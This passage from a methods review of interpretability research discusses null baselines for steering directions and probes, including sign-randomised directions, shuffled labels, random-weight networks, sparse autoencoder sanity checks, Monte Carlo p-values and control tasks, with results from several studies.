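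*Sign-randomised* directions resemble a mean difference most closely, because they reuse the researcher's own pairs. The researcher computes the difference within each pair, reverses its sign with probability one half, and averages the results. The texts, the activations and the procedure stay the same, but the labels within each pair are now assigned at random.

### SteerCheck

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested one steering direction against three of these families: isotropic directions, directions within the top eight principal components, and sign-randomised directions. The steering direction is a mean difference meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, an open model. The researchers added it at layer 28 and measured how much this increased the model's preference for the intended one of two answers, over 128 test items. Because vectors of equal length can disturb a model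 to very different degrees, they scaled every direction until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount.

They drew 320 directions from each family and fixed the criteria in advance. To pass against a family, the real direction needed a significantly larger mean effect than that family's directions, at the 1% level after correction for the three comparisons. Its seventh-smallest effect among the 128 items also had to be significantly larger, to check that the benefit wasn't confined to some items. The real direction's mean effect was 4.23.

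| Family | Standard deviation of cosine with real direction | Share with cosine of at least .5 | 95th percentile of mean effect | Draws above 4.23 | Test on mean effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | .014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 | pass |
| Principal components | .338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 | pass |
| Sign-randomised | .577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 | fail |

The real direction failed against all three families on the seventh-smallest effect, so the overall result was negative. Luo and colleagues take this to mean that the test did not establish that the effect is specific to the direction, but they do not treat it as evidence that the effect isn't specific. They do not know how reliably this part of the test would detect a real effect.

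The cosines help to explain the results on the mean effect. The isotropic figure of .014 is what 1/√*d* predicts for this model's 5,120 dimensions. The figure for principal components is close to 1/√8, which suggests that the steering direction lies almost entirely within the top eight. Sign-randomised directions overlap with the real one even more, because the pairs partly agree with one another. In the extreme case where all the differences are identical, any sum of them with random signs lies along the same line as the real direction, unless it cancels to zero. More generally, if *d*ᵢ is the difference within pair *i* and *u* is the real direction scaled to length one, the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

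*A* = rms(*d*ᵢ · *u*) / rms(|*d*ᵢ|)

where rms is the square root of the mean square over all pairs. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more of them does not reduce the overlap. The formula gives .606 here, close to the observed .577. In 21 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the simulated spread ranged from .44 to .92.

Among the sign-randomised directions, the Spearman correlation between effect and cosine with the real direction was .94. The four that outperformed the real direction were close variants of it, with cosines between .80 and .93. The real direction's failure to beat all the randomised ones therefore doesn't mean that unrelated directions work equally well.

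Luo and colleagues caution that this overlap does not invalidate the test. The test is valid if each pair is equally likely to point either way when the concept makes no difference, and overlap does not violate that condition. But overlap does limit which alternatives the test can distinguish from the real direction. They did the cosine analysis after seeing the results and left the original verdict unchanged. Sign-randomising also cannot separate the concept from the first word of each answer. The intended answer always begins with "No" and the other with "Yes", so reversing a pair swaps these words along with the concept.

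Some directions passed the full test. Directions that make the model continue English text in French passed in both Qwen3-14B and a DeepSeek model, under a variant of the test that balanced the random signs within blocks of pairs. A direction for reducing toxic language passed only in the DeepSeek model. None of these three passes was robust to small departures from the assumption about the signs.

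Passing a comparison with isotropic directions alone is only weak evidence for a direction. Directions with a cosine of only about .30 to the real one produced 73% of its effect, which was larger than the effect of 95% of isotropic directions. The isotropic directions had a mean effect of 1.12 rather than zero because reversing a vector that is added to a model does not exactly reverse the effect on its output. The symmetry argument therefore applies to rankings but not to steering. The steering results come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, but the cosines depend only on stored activations, so a researcher can also compute them for a ranking direction.

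A direction can outperform random directions and still be mislabeled. Luo and colleagues tested steering directions in Qwen3-14B and the DeepSeek model on 64 facts, each with one prompt from a user who is wrong and one from a user who is right. They scored the answers in two ways. In all four combinations of model and score, steering increased support for the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three, it also reduced that support when the user was right, as one would expect from a direction for disagreeing with the user. This pattern showed up in the paired prompts but not in the comparisons with random directions.

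## What should a ranking be compared with besides random directions?

Researchers should also compare a ranking with those the same procedure produces when the labels, seed words or model weights contain no information about the concept, and with rankings based on simple features of the text. A comparison with random directions leaves the labels, seed words, weights and texts unchanged, so a direction can beat random ones because it fits the labels by chance, or because the texts contain obvious clues that can be found without a language model. Each baseline below removes one possible source of the ranking and keeps the others.

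| Baseline | What it keeps | What it destroys | What a better score makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels or ratings | Representations, fitting procedure, set of labels | Link between items and labels | Chance agreement, including overfitting |
| Shuffled seed words | Representations, ratings, list of seeds | Which end each seed belongs to | That any axis between these words would do |
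| Network with random weights | Architecture, input text | Everything learned in training | That the input text and the architecture are enough |
| Random blocks on trained embeddings | Architecture, learned word vectors | Learned processing in the layers | That the word vectors are enough |
| Simple text features | Words or length of each text | The language model itself | That obvious properties of the text are enough |

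A direction can easily beat shuffled labels and still do no better in a trained network than in a random one.

### Shuffled labels and seed words

To shuffle the labels, a researcher deals the ratings out among the items at random and then repeats the whole procedure, including any fitting and any choice of layer. The fitting has to be repeated because, as Erk and Apidianaki found, a direction with enough free weights fits even scrambled ratings perfectly. On held-out items, the shuffled scores average out at chance, and their spread shows how high a score chance can produce. (Control tasks, which give each word one fixed random label, use a similar idea to detect probes that memorise words.)

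Free shuffling treats the items as interchangeable, which they often aren't. French towns, for instance, have similar coordinates and probably similar vectors. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that grouped samples require shuffles that preserve the grouping. For example, shuffling coordinates only among places in the same country keeps every place in the right country, so it tests only the order within countries.

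To shuffle the seed words, a researcher pools them and randomly reassigns them to the two ends of the axis. With few seeds, there are few possible splits. Grand and colleagues' size axis has three words at each end, and there are only 20 ways to split six words like this. Even if the real axis matches the ratings better than the other 19, that would happen by chance one time in 20.

The shuffled axes also keep some of the concept. If the six words are equally far from neutral in size, nine of the 19 other divisions keep a third of the original contrast, nine have a contrast a third as large in the opposite direction, and one reverses it completely. Some shuffled axes may therefore still rank items by size, so a real axis could be good even if it doesn't outperform all of them.

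Randomly chosen seeds are not a null baseline if they keep their order. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) describes a time axis built from randomly selected seeds, with the earlier ones assigned to the early end. The axis still recovered time, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on using the most extreme seeds. But the order of the seeds had already given the axis information about time.

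### The Monte Carlo p-value

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. With *B* random draws from a null baseline, one can compute it as

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (*B* + 1)

The formula counts the observed result as one more draw because, if the labels have nothing to do with the representations, the real labelling is another shuffle. Its result is then equally likely to take any of the *B* + 1 places in the combined list. The chance that it comes first is 1/(*B* + 1), which is also the smallest p-value the test can give. That minimum is 0.048 with 20 draws and 0.0099 with 100.

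In SteerCheck, Luo and colleagues drew 320 sign-randomised directions, and four had a larger mean effect than the real direction. This gives p = (1 + 4)/321 = 0.016, which is above their 1% threshold. None of the 320 isotropic directions had a larger effect, so p = 1/321 = 0.0031. With three comparisons, the simplest correction divides the 1% threshold by three, which gives 0.0033. The isotropic comparison still passes, but it could not have passed with fewer than 299 draws, however large the effect.

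Many researchers leave out the added ones and divide the number of larger null results by *B*. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that this produces too many false positives. With 20 draws and a 5% level, the observed result counts as significant if it ranks first or second among 21, which happens by chance 9.5% of the time. The error gets worse with many tests. In their example, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, and no gene has a real effect, but about 30 genes still get a p-value of zero. Correcting for the number of tests by multiplying each p-value by it doesn't change the zeros, so all 30 genes remain significant.

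### Choosing the best of many rankings

Researchers rarely compute only one ranking. Three sets of seed words, 24 layers and a choice between the last token and the average over tokens give 3 × 24 × 2 = 144 rankings for one concept. Even if none of them were related to the concept, about seven would pass a test at the 5% level. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the level by the number of tests, here to 0.05/144 = 0.00035. Reaching that level takes at least 2,879 shuffles. The correction is also too strict when many of the rankings are nearly the same, as those from neighbouring layers usually are.

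The *maximum-statistic method*, which Westfall and Young described in 1993, takes this similarity into account. For each shuffle of the ratings, the researcher recomputes all 144 correlations and keeps only the largest. The researcher then compares the largest correlation from the unshuffled ratings with these maxima. All 144 rankings have to use the same shuffle, because separate shuffles would make similar rankings look independent.

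Suppose the best of the 144 rankings has a correlation of 0.36 with the ratings of 50 words. In 999 shuffles, that ranking's correlation reaches 0.36 only 5 times, so its own p-value is 6/1,000 = 0.006. But the largest of the 144 correlations reaches 0.36 in 119 shuffles, so the corrected p-value is 120/1,000 = 0.12. The Bonferroni correction would give 0.006 × 144, or 0.86. If the rankings use word lists of different lengths, their correlations should be put on a common scale before the maximum is taken, because short lists produce large correlations by chance more often.

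Gröger and colleagues applied the maximum-statistic method to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as AI models become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even between image models and text models. To measure this, researchers give two models matching inputs, compare every layer of one with every layer of the other, and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, and so more chances of a good match. With some similarity measures, unrelated representations also score higher when they have more dimensions.

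Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which image went with which text, using the same shuffle for all layers, and recorded the highest score from any pair of layers each time. They took the 95th percentile *c* of the real and shuffled results and rescaled the real score *s* to (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), or zero if *s* was below *c*. A raw score of 0.30 with *c* = 0.20 becomes 0.125. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum did not work, because the result still grew with the number of layers.

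Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 images with matching texts. One popular measure, linear CKA, compares the models' similarity scores for all pairs of inputs. Its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Another measure counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. The overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%, whatever the number of dimensions, and this measure's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close neighbours but not on the overall layout.

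In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) used the same correction but disagreed with this conclusion. They linked all the inputs in each model into a single network with the smallest possible total distance, then counted the links that two models shared. This count reflects the overall layout, and its upward trend remained after the correction. The trend flattened as they required the lengths of the shared links to agree more closely, and the same happened with nearest neighbours. In their view, models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and overall, but much less on the distances between them. The shuffles removed the inflation for both teams, but they could not show which team had described the remaining similarity correctly.

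### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they tested many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some where the signal seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, later revised) repeats the demonstration on BERT, an early language model from Google, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. The researchers gave this network 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged each layer's activations over the tokens. Some principal components of these averages correlated significantly, at the 5% level, with whether the review was positive or negative. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they do not expect these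 correlations to survive a correction. But a probe trained on the random network's activations predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences left out of its training.

The probe probably succeeds because a network with random weights still gives the same word a similar vector each time. "Awful" and "wonderful" therefore shift a sentence's average vector in different but consistent directions. The probe can learn from the labels what each direction means, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

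A probe can beat chance even on a network that has learned nothing, so the researchers compared the trained BERT with 100 copies that had new random weights. They trained a probe on each layer of each network, using 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The trained model's advantage grew toward the later layers, and it may have been real but too small for this test to detect.

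They repeated the test with parts of speech, such as noun and verb, on 500 sentences. Only the middle layers of the trained model beat the random networks. The trained model's advantage had looked much larger against the usual baseline, which always guesses the most common part of speech.

If a probe scores no higher on a trained model than on a random network, its score gives no evidence that the model computed the information, though the layer may still contain it. Much of the information about parts of speech, for example, is in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting how much higher the trained model scores than the random networks. This matters less to someone who only wants to sort reviews by sentiment, since a ranking can be useful whether or not the model computed the information behind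 it.

### Where the map comes from

A baseline that keeps a model's trained embeddings but randomizes the blocks after them can separate what the model learns about single words from what its later layers do with them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this baseline to re-examine Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that language models represent the locations of places. The paper trains the same kind of probe on Pythia-160m, a small open model, and measures success by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average location.

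The input embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. The researchers then kept these embeddings and randomised the blocks above them 100 times, and R² at the last layer was still about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the final layers, the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation of the random networks' scores, which is strong evidence that the trained layers improve the map. A small improvement can span that many standard deviations because the 100 networks shared the same embeddings and so differed little.

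*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation for the map in the embeddings. How often two place names occur together in text depends mainly on the distance between the places. The paper proves that a linear probe can recover coordinates from the geometry of word embeddings trained on such data, and the same argument applies to dates.

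Word embeddings can also serve as a baseline. Gurnee and Tegmark probed their models only from the first layer onward, so their results do not show what was present before any processing. Barenholtz represented each place in their data by averaging older, fixed vectors for the words in its name. These averages predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with the 0.88 to 0.91 that Gurnee and Tegmark reported for the much larger Llama-2 models.

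Part of this gap comes from names that several places share or that contain words with other meanings. Barenholtz also tested vectors trained on Wikipedia, with a separate vector for each article, so different places called Paris are already distinguished. These matched Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on historical figures' years of death. These vectors are also fixed, so a model can reach the same scores without working anything out from context. But someone had to match each name to its article first, which a language model has to do itself.

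For longer texts, averaged word vectors amount to a weighted word count. The projection score of the average is

Σ *f*(*w*) · score(*w*)

where *f*(*w*) is the share of the text that consists of the word *w*. A ranking that this baseline reproduces needs no grammar, word order or context. Leaving out the obvious words is not enough to rule it out. Barenholtz used stories about twelve emotions whose writer, another language model, had instructions never to name the emotion or use a direct synonym. Averaged word vectors still separated each emotion from the other eleven with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, presumably because stories about grief share other words too. Counts of single words and the length of each text are simpler baselines still, and they take a few minutes to run.

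### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which approximate activations as sums of a few learned directions, pose the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers have a language model describe what the texts that most strongly activate one of these directions have in common. A second model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the direction. Many researchers have taken good predictions as a sign that the autoencoder has found concepts used by the model being studied.

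In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In the larger models, descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained originals. As a further control, they replaced a trained model's input embeddings with fresh random noise at every token, so a word no longer had a consistent vector. Scores fell to near chance. This fits the explanation for the random BERT, that consistent word vectors are enough to make a random network look meaningful.

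The scores did not reflect a difference between the directions in the trained and random models. In the trained models, more distinct tokens activated a typical direction in later layers, while in the random models most directions stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Copies whose random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones resembled the trained model more closely than Pythia's own weights from before training did, so a comparison with untrained weights alone may make a method look better than it is. However, Heap and colleagues found lower scores for random networks in the smallest models, and they cite earlier work on one-layer language models and on chess in which trained and random networks clearly differed.

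In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They report that these partly randomised autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones on three standard tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept from single directions, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's answers.

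These figures need careful reading because the most successful baseline was only partly random. Each direction could move during training as long as its cosine with its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. In the 2,304 dimensions of the main model, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given concept, but training under this rule could raise that to about 0.6. When the directions could not move, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 with full training, so the editing test does detect some of what training adds.

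The test of single directions fared worse, since even fixed random directions matched the trained ones at one setting. The researchers attribute this to the number of directions. For each concept, the test picks the best of 73,728, and some will match almost any concept by chance. The same problem arises when choosing the best of many rankings, and the remedy is to compare the trained autoencoder's best direction with the random autoencoder's best direction, picked in the same way. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

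### Objections to testing against null models

Some researchers would rather improve the methods than add statistical tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the improvements so far, such as limits on probe complexity, are themselves statistical remedies invented case by case. Researchers also need evidence that a new method is better, and they would have it if the old method failed on a random network and the new one didn't.

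Others object that a network carries out one particular algorithm, which researchers should find instead of comparing scores. The paper replies that the evidence must then single out that algorithm, and often it doesn't. Its smallest example is a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone reproduces the network's behaviour when the other is set to 0. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because explaining the output by one unit is as simple as explaining it by the other. To see that both units matter, researchers have to set one of them to 1 while the input is 0. A null baseline wouldn't reveal this, because both explanations fit perfectly and neither fit is due to chance.

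Another, more practical view is that an explanation is good if it helps with a task. The paper agrees with much of this view but points out that a measure of usefulness can also mislead if nobody knows what a random network would score. It accepts purely descriptive statistics for claims about what activations correlate with, but not for claims about what a component does.

These comparisons take less compute than it may seem, because shuffling labels reuses stored activations and randomising a network requires no training. The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random, but this adds little for rankings. Projecting rotated activations onto a fixed direction is the same as projecting the original ones onto an isotropic random direction, and a standard linear probe retrained after the rotation makes the same predictions as before.

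The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. A researcher can sort words along a hundred directions to see what turns up, but must then test any promising ranking on new items.

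## Has the probe found the concept or memorised the labels?

A probe can score highly without finding the concept, by recognising individual words and memorising the label each one had in training. Suppose a probe predicts parts of speech. Most English words are nearly always the same part of speech. If "table" is a noun throughout the training sentences, a probe that can recognise "table" from its activation will also label it correctly in new sentences, even if it hasn't found anything that nouns have in common. Testing the probe on new sentences doesn't expose this, because they contain mostly the same words.

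### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. A control task keeps the real task's sentences and set of possible labels but replaces the true labels with random ones. Each word gets its label from an independent random draw (*randomness*) and keeps that label at every occurrence (*structure*). In part-of-speech tagging, for example, "table" might always be labelled an adverb and "chair" a preposition. Grammar and meaning don't help predict these labels, so the probe has to learn them word by word.

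*Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Without the structure requirement, selectivity would be a poor measure of memorising. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled the control labels across whole sequences, so there was no fixed link between an input and its label. The control probes scored between 0.498 and 0.502 on a task where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so selectivity was roughly the real accuracy minus the guessing rate.

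Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that computes each word's vector from the whole sentence. They used about 40,000 training sentences and 45 part-of-speech labels, and compared a linear probe with a small neural network that had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. They also probed an untrained network that received ELMo's trained word vectors as input.

| Representation | Probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
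|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers | network | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | network | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

On layer 1, the network beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real task but by 21.6 points on the control task. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, since it did almost as well on meaningless labels. Most of its 1,000 hidden units were also unnecessary. With 10, it still scored 97.2% on the real task, while its control accuracy fell to 80.6%.

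ELMo's layer 2 has slightly lower accuracy than layer 1 but higher selectivity, so the two measures rank the layers in opposite orders. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise in layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that this may explain its higher accuracy. If so, layer 1 need not represent parts of speech any better. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because they measure how much a probe could memorise from each layer, not how much it relied on memorisation in the real task.

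### Random scores for a ranking

To adapt the control task to a ranking, a researcher gives each concept a random score and fits a direction to these scores in the same way as to the real ones. The researcher then compares how well the two directions rank the training items and the held-out items.

If each concept has only one vector, as in a word embedding, this control is the same as shuffling the ratings. It adds something when a concept occurs many times. Suppose a researcher wants a direction for size and has 50 animals in 40 sentences each, which gives 2,000 activations of 1,000 numbers. Even with twice as many examples as dimensions, a direction fitted to random scores can rank almost all 2,000 activations correctly if each animal's activation changes little from sentence to sentence. This is because the scores differ only between animals, and 49 dimensions are enough to put 50 average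 vectors in any order. The direction can also rank new sentences about the same animals.

Memorisation doesn't help the probe if the researcher holds out ten animals along with all their sentences. An unseen animal's random score is unrelated to the training data, so the control correlation averages zero. A direction can predict the real sizes of unseen animals only if something in the activations varies with size across animals. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes language models on character counting, uses this argument to justify omitting control tasks. No word appears in both its training and test sets, so a probe that had memorised words would perform at chance.

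Random scores are still useful after such a split, because they show how good a fit on the training items could arise by chance. With all 1,000 dimensions, any scores fit perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the probe has found the concept. If the researcher uses only the top five principal components, random scores will on average reach an R² of about 5/39, or 0.13, on the 40 training animals. An R² of 0.7 for the real scores would then be some evidence that they are related to the representations, even before the test on new animals.

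A direction may still place an unseen wolf near the dogs it was trained on, just as a probe can put an unseen French town in France. We can test for this by training a control direction on random scores shared by all animals in a family, because that direction also benefits from placing the wolf among the dogs. Giving each animal its own random score removes that benefit, so it can't reveal the problem.

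Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, used a control of this kind for numerical properties, including the populations of cities and countries. They shuffled the values ten times and computed

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

When a linear probe was used to predict country populations, GPT-2 had the highest error reduction of six models, at 0.372, even though it also had the largest error on the real task. It ranked first only because its control error was even larger.

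Subtracting a control score can mislead in the same way. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), some probes predicted statistics of short word sequences. The control probes could not predict labels for unseen sequences, and selectivity was higher than the real probe's R². This can happen because R² is negative when predictions are worse than always guessing the average. If the real R² is 0.4 and the control R² is −0.1, selectivity is 0.5. Researchers should report both scores as well as the difference.

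### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between finding a concept and memorising labels as a false dichotomy. In their view, a probe estimates the mutual information between the label *T* and the representation *R*:

I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*)

H(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. A probe's expected loss on new data can't be lower than H(*T* | *R*), so H(*T*) minus the loss is a lower bound on the information the representation carries about the label. For English parts of speech, they estimate an uncertainty of 3.61 bits, and their probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23, so BERT's vectors carry at least about 3.4 bits. A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound, so they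 recommend using the most accurate one available, however complex it is.

Pimentel and colleagues themselves point out an awkward consequence of this reasoning. Processing a sentence can't add information about its grammar, and BERT doesn't lose any, since two different sentences practically never produce identical vectors. A perfect probe would therefore find exactly as much grammatical information in BERT's vectors as in the original sentence. They conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract the information, but they don't offer a way to measure this.

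The objection is weaker against a ranking, because a ranking is already a claim about how easily the information can be extracted, namely that one direction is enough to order the items. If a deep network recovered the animals' sizes, that would show that the representations contain the information, but not that size lies along a line.

Pimentel and colleagues also criticise the control tasks. A control task gives each word only one label, although real words can be ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb). The best solution to such a task is a lookup table that returns the training label for known words and the most common label for new ones. If 5% of the test words are new and the most common label is right for 13% of those, the table scores 95.65%. Choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, and Pimentel and colleagues ask why that is desirable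 when people also learn words by memorising them. But the probe memorises labels that the researcher supplied, so its memory is not evidence of what the language model represents.

Low selectivity doesn't show that a property is missing. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* reports negative selectivity for two properties of sentence structure that depend more on context than on the word. Their selectivity still rose steadily as the language model trained, which suggests that the model was learning something about them.

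Pimentel and colleagues instead keep the real labels and replace the representation with a poorer one, such as a fixed vector for each word, much like the word-embedding baselines in the previous section. A multilingual BERT gave more information about parts of speech than fixed word vectors in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the estimated gain was −4.2%, although in theory the gain cannot be negative. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to limited training data, so their estimates also depend on how well the probe learns.

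Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the dichotomy by writing the probe's loss as

loss = H(*T*) − I(*T*; *R*) + KL

where KL measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. A low loss can come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task well, so the two explanations are distinct.

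Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that selectivity and the alternative from Pimentel and colleagues are nearly equivalent, but the evidence for this is weak. The derivation assumes that the representation contains no information about the control labels. That can't be true of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, because a probe reached 92.8% accuracy on them. In an experiment with more than 10,000 probe settings, the Spearman correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. Zhu and Rudzicz treat this as high agreement because the correlations between the accuracy and loss versions of each criterion were similarly low. But that only shows that those versions agree poorly too.

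### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the representations but only Alice has the labels, and the measure is the number of bits she needs to send them to Bob. If a shared probe gives the correct label of item *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, sending that label takes −log₂ *p*ᵢ bits. A label with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability close to 1 takes almost none.

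Bob also needs the probe. In the *online code*, Alice sends a first small block of labels without any probe. They both train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the representations, the probe learns it early and the remaining labels take few bits to send. Random labels keep taking more bits for longer because the probe can predict a word's label only after training on that word. A second method, the *variational code*, counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights.

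On ELMo's input word vectors, a network with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on parts of speech and 96.3% on the control task, so selectivity was negative. Code lengths gave a more sensible order, with the online code taking 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the control labels. Accuracy was higher on the control task for eight of ten probe designs, but the code for the real labels was shorter for all ten. The variational code led to the same conclusions, although *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which variational codes gave much looser estimates than online codes.

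Description length doesn't always agree with selectivity. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the part-of-speech code was shorter for layer 1 of ELMo than for layer 2 (96 against 115 kilobits), but selectivity was higher for layer 2. Code length reflects how easily the probe learns parts of speech by any method, including recognising words. Selectivity also depends on how hard it is to memorise words from that layer.

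*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines a measure of information that depends on how much data the probe has seen. The measure is zero with no data and approaches the true mutual information as the data grow. A simple version for rankings is to fit the direction on 10, 20 and 40 concepts and test it on new ones each time. If a direction ranks new concepts well after ten examples, the pattern is stronger than if it needs forty.

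### Does control accuracy depend only on the probe?

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that accuracy on a control task depends on the representation more than Hewitt and Liang's account implies. Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe itself can learn a control task, because the labels are random. Li and colleagues trained a prefix, a set of vectors placed before the input, that makes GPT-2 itself output the label without a separate probe. They compared this method with two ordinary probes, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

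| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real (%) | Trained GPT-2, control (%) | Selectivity | Random GPT-2, real (%) | Random GPT-2, control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting is the worst of the three methods by selectivity but the best by the comparison with random weights, because on the random copy it barely beats always guessing the most common part of speech (12.58%). Li and colleagues doubt the assumption behind control tasks that control accuracy depends only on the probe, because prompting's control accuracy dropped from 74.48% to 7.66% when random weights replaced the trained ones.

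The two results are compatible if we separate the steps of a control task. The probe has to identify the word and then output its label. The probe stores the labels, but how easily it can identify the word depends on the representation. Hewitt and Liang's results already showed this, since control accuracy differed between ELMo's layers. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing ordinary probes on the same representation. A difference in selectivity between layers or models may mean only that words are easier to identify in one of them.

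### Controls for a particular shortcut

In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to report control-task results and use the simplest adequate probe. They also take high selectivity to mean that the representation really encodes the property. That goes too far because, as they note themselves, a probe can succeed by detecting something correlated with the property, such as word frequency.

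Suppose a direction fitted to animal sizes orders the animals by how common their names are, and this order correlates at 0.6 with size. On unseen animals, the direction will still correlate at about 0.6 with size, while the random control will average zero. The difference is about 0.6, even though the direction doesn't represent size. Selectivity measures how much a probe could achieve by memorising, but doesn't test whether the direction tracks the concept it is named after.

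A control can test for another shortcut if the researcher builds that shortcut into it. *Excess Separability* (2026) compares two sets of items to probe for signs that a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. A control with random labels would not show whether the probe relies on differences in wording between the sets, so the method also requires comparing the probe with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences alone.

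In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took the activation at each token of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, and inserted it into a run where the model had to answer the same question directly. If the answer was then correct, they labelled the activation "recovering". Linear probes predicted this label on new questions with a mean AUROC of 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B, over 25 tasks. But activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. Mehrafarin and Konstas designed controls for this.

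Their first control gives all activations at the same position one random label, just as the original control tasks gave each word one random label. The control probes had a mean AUROC of 0.615 for Llama and 0.599 for Qwen, so they could decode position to some extent. The second control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between activation and label. These control probes reached only 0.552 for Llama and 0.532 for Qwen.

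Subtracting the second control leaves a mean selectivity of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. These are differences in AUROC, so they aren't comparable with ELMo's 26 percentage points. Selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, although the lowest, for Qwen on questions about causes, was only 0.042. Position therefore explains little of the probes' success. Question difficulty could still explain some of it. The shuffle also mixes labels from different questions, so a probe that only detected easy questions would beat this control too.

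## Could the direction be ordering items by something else?

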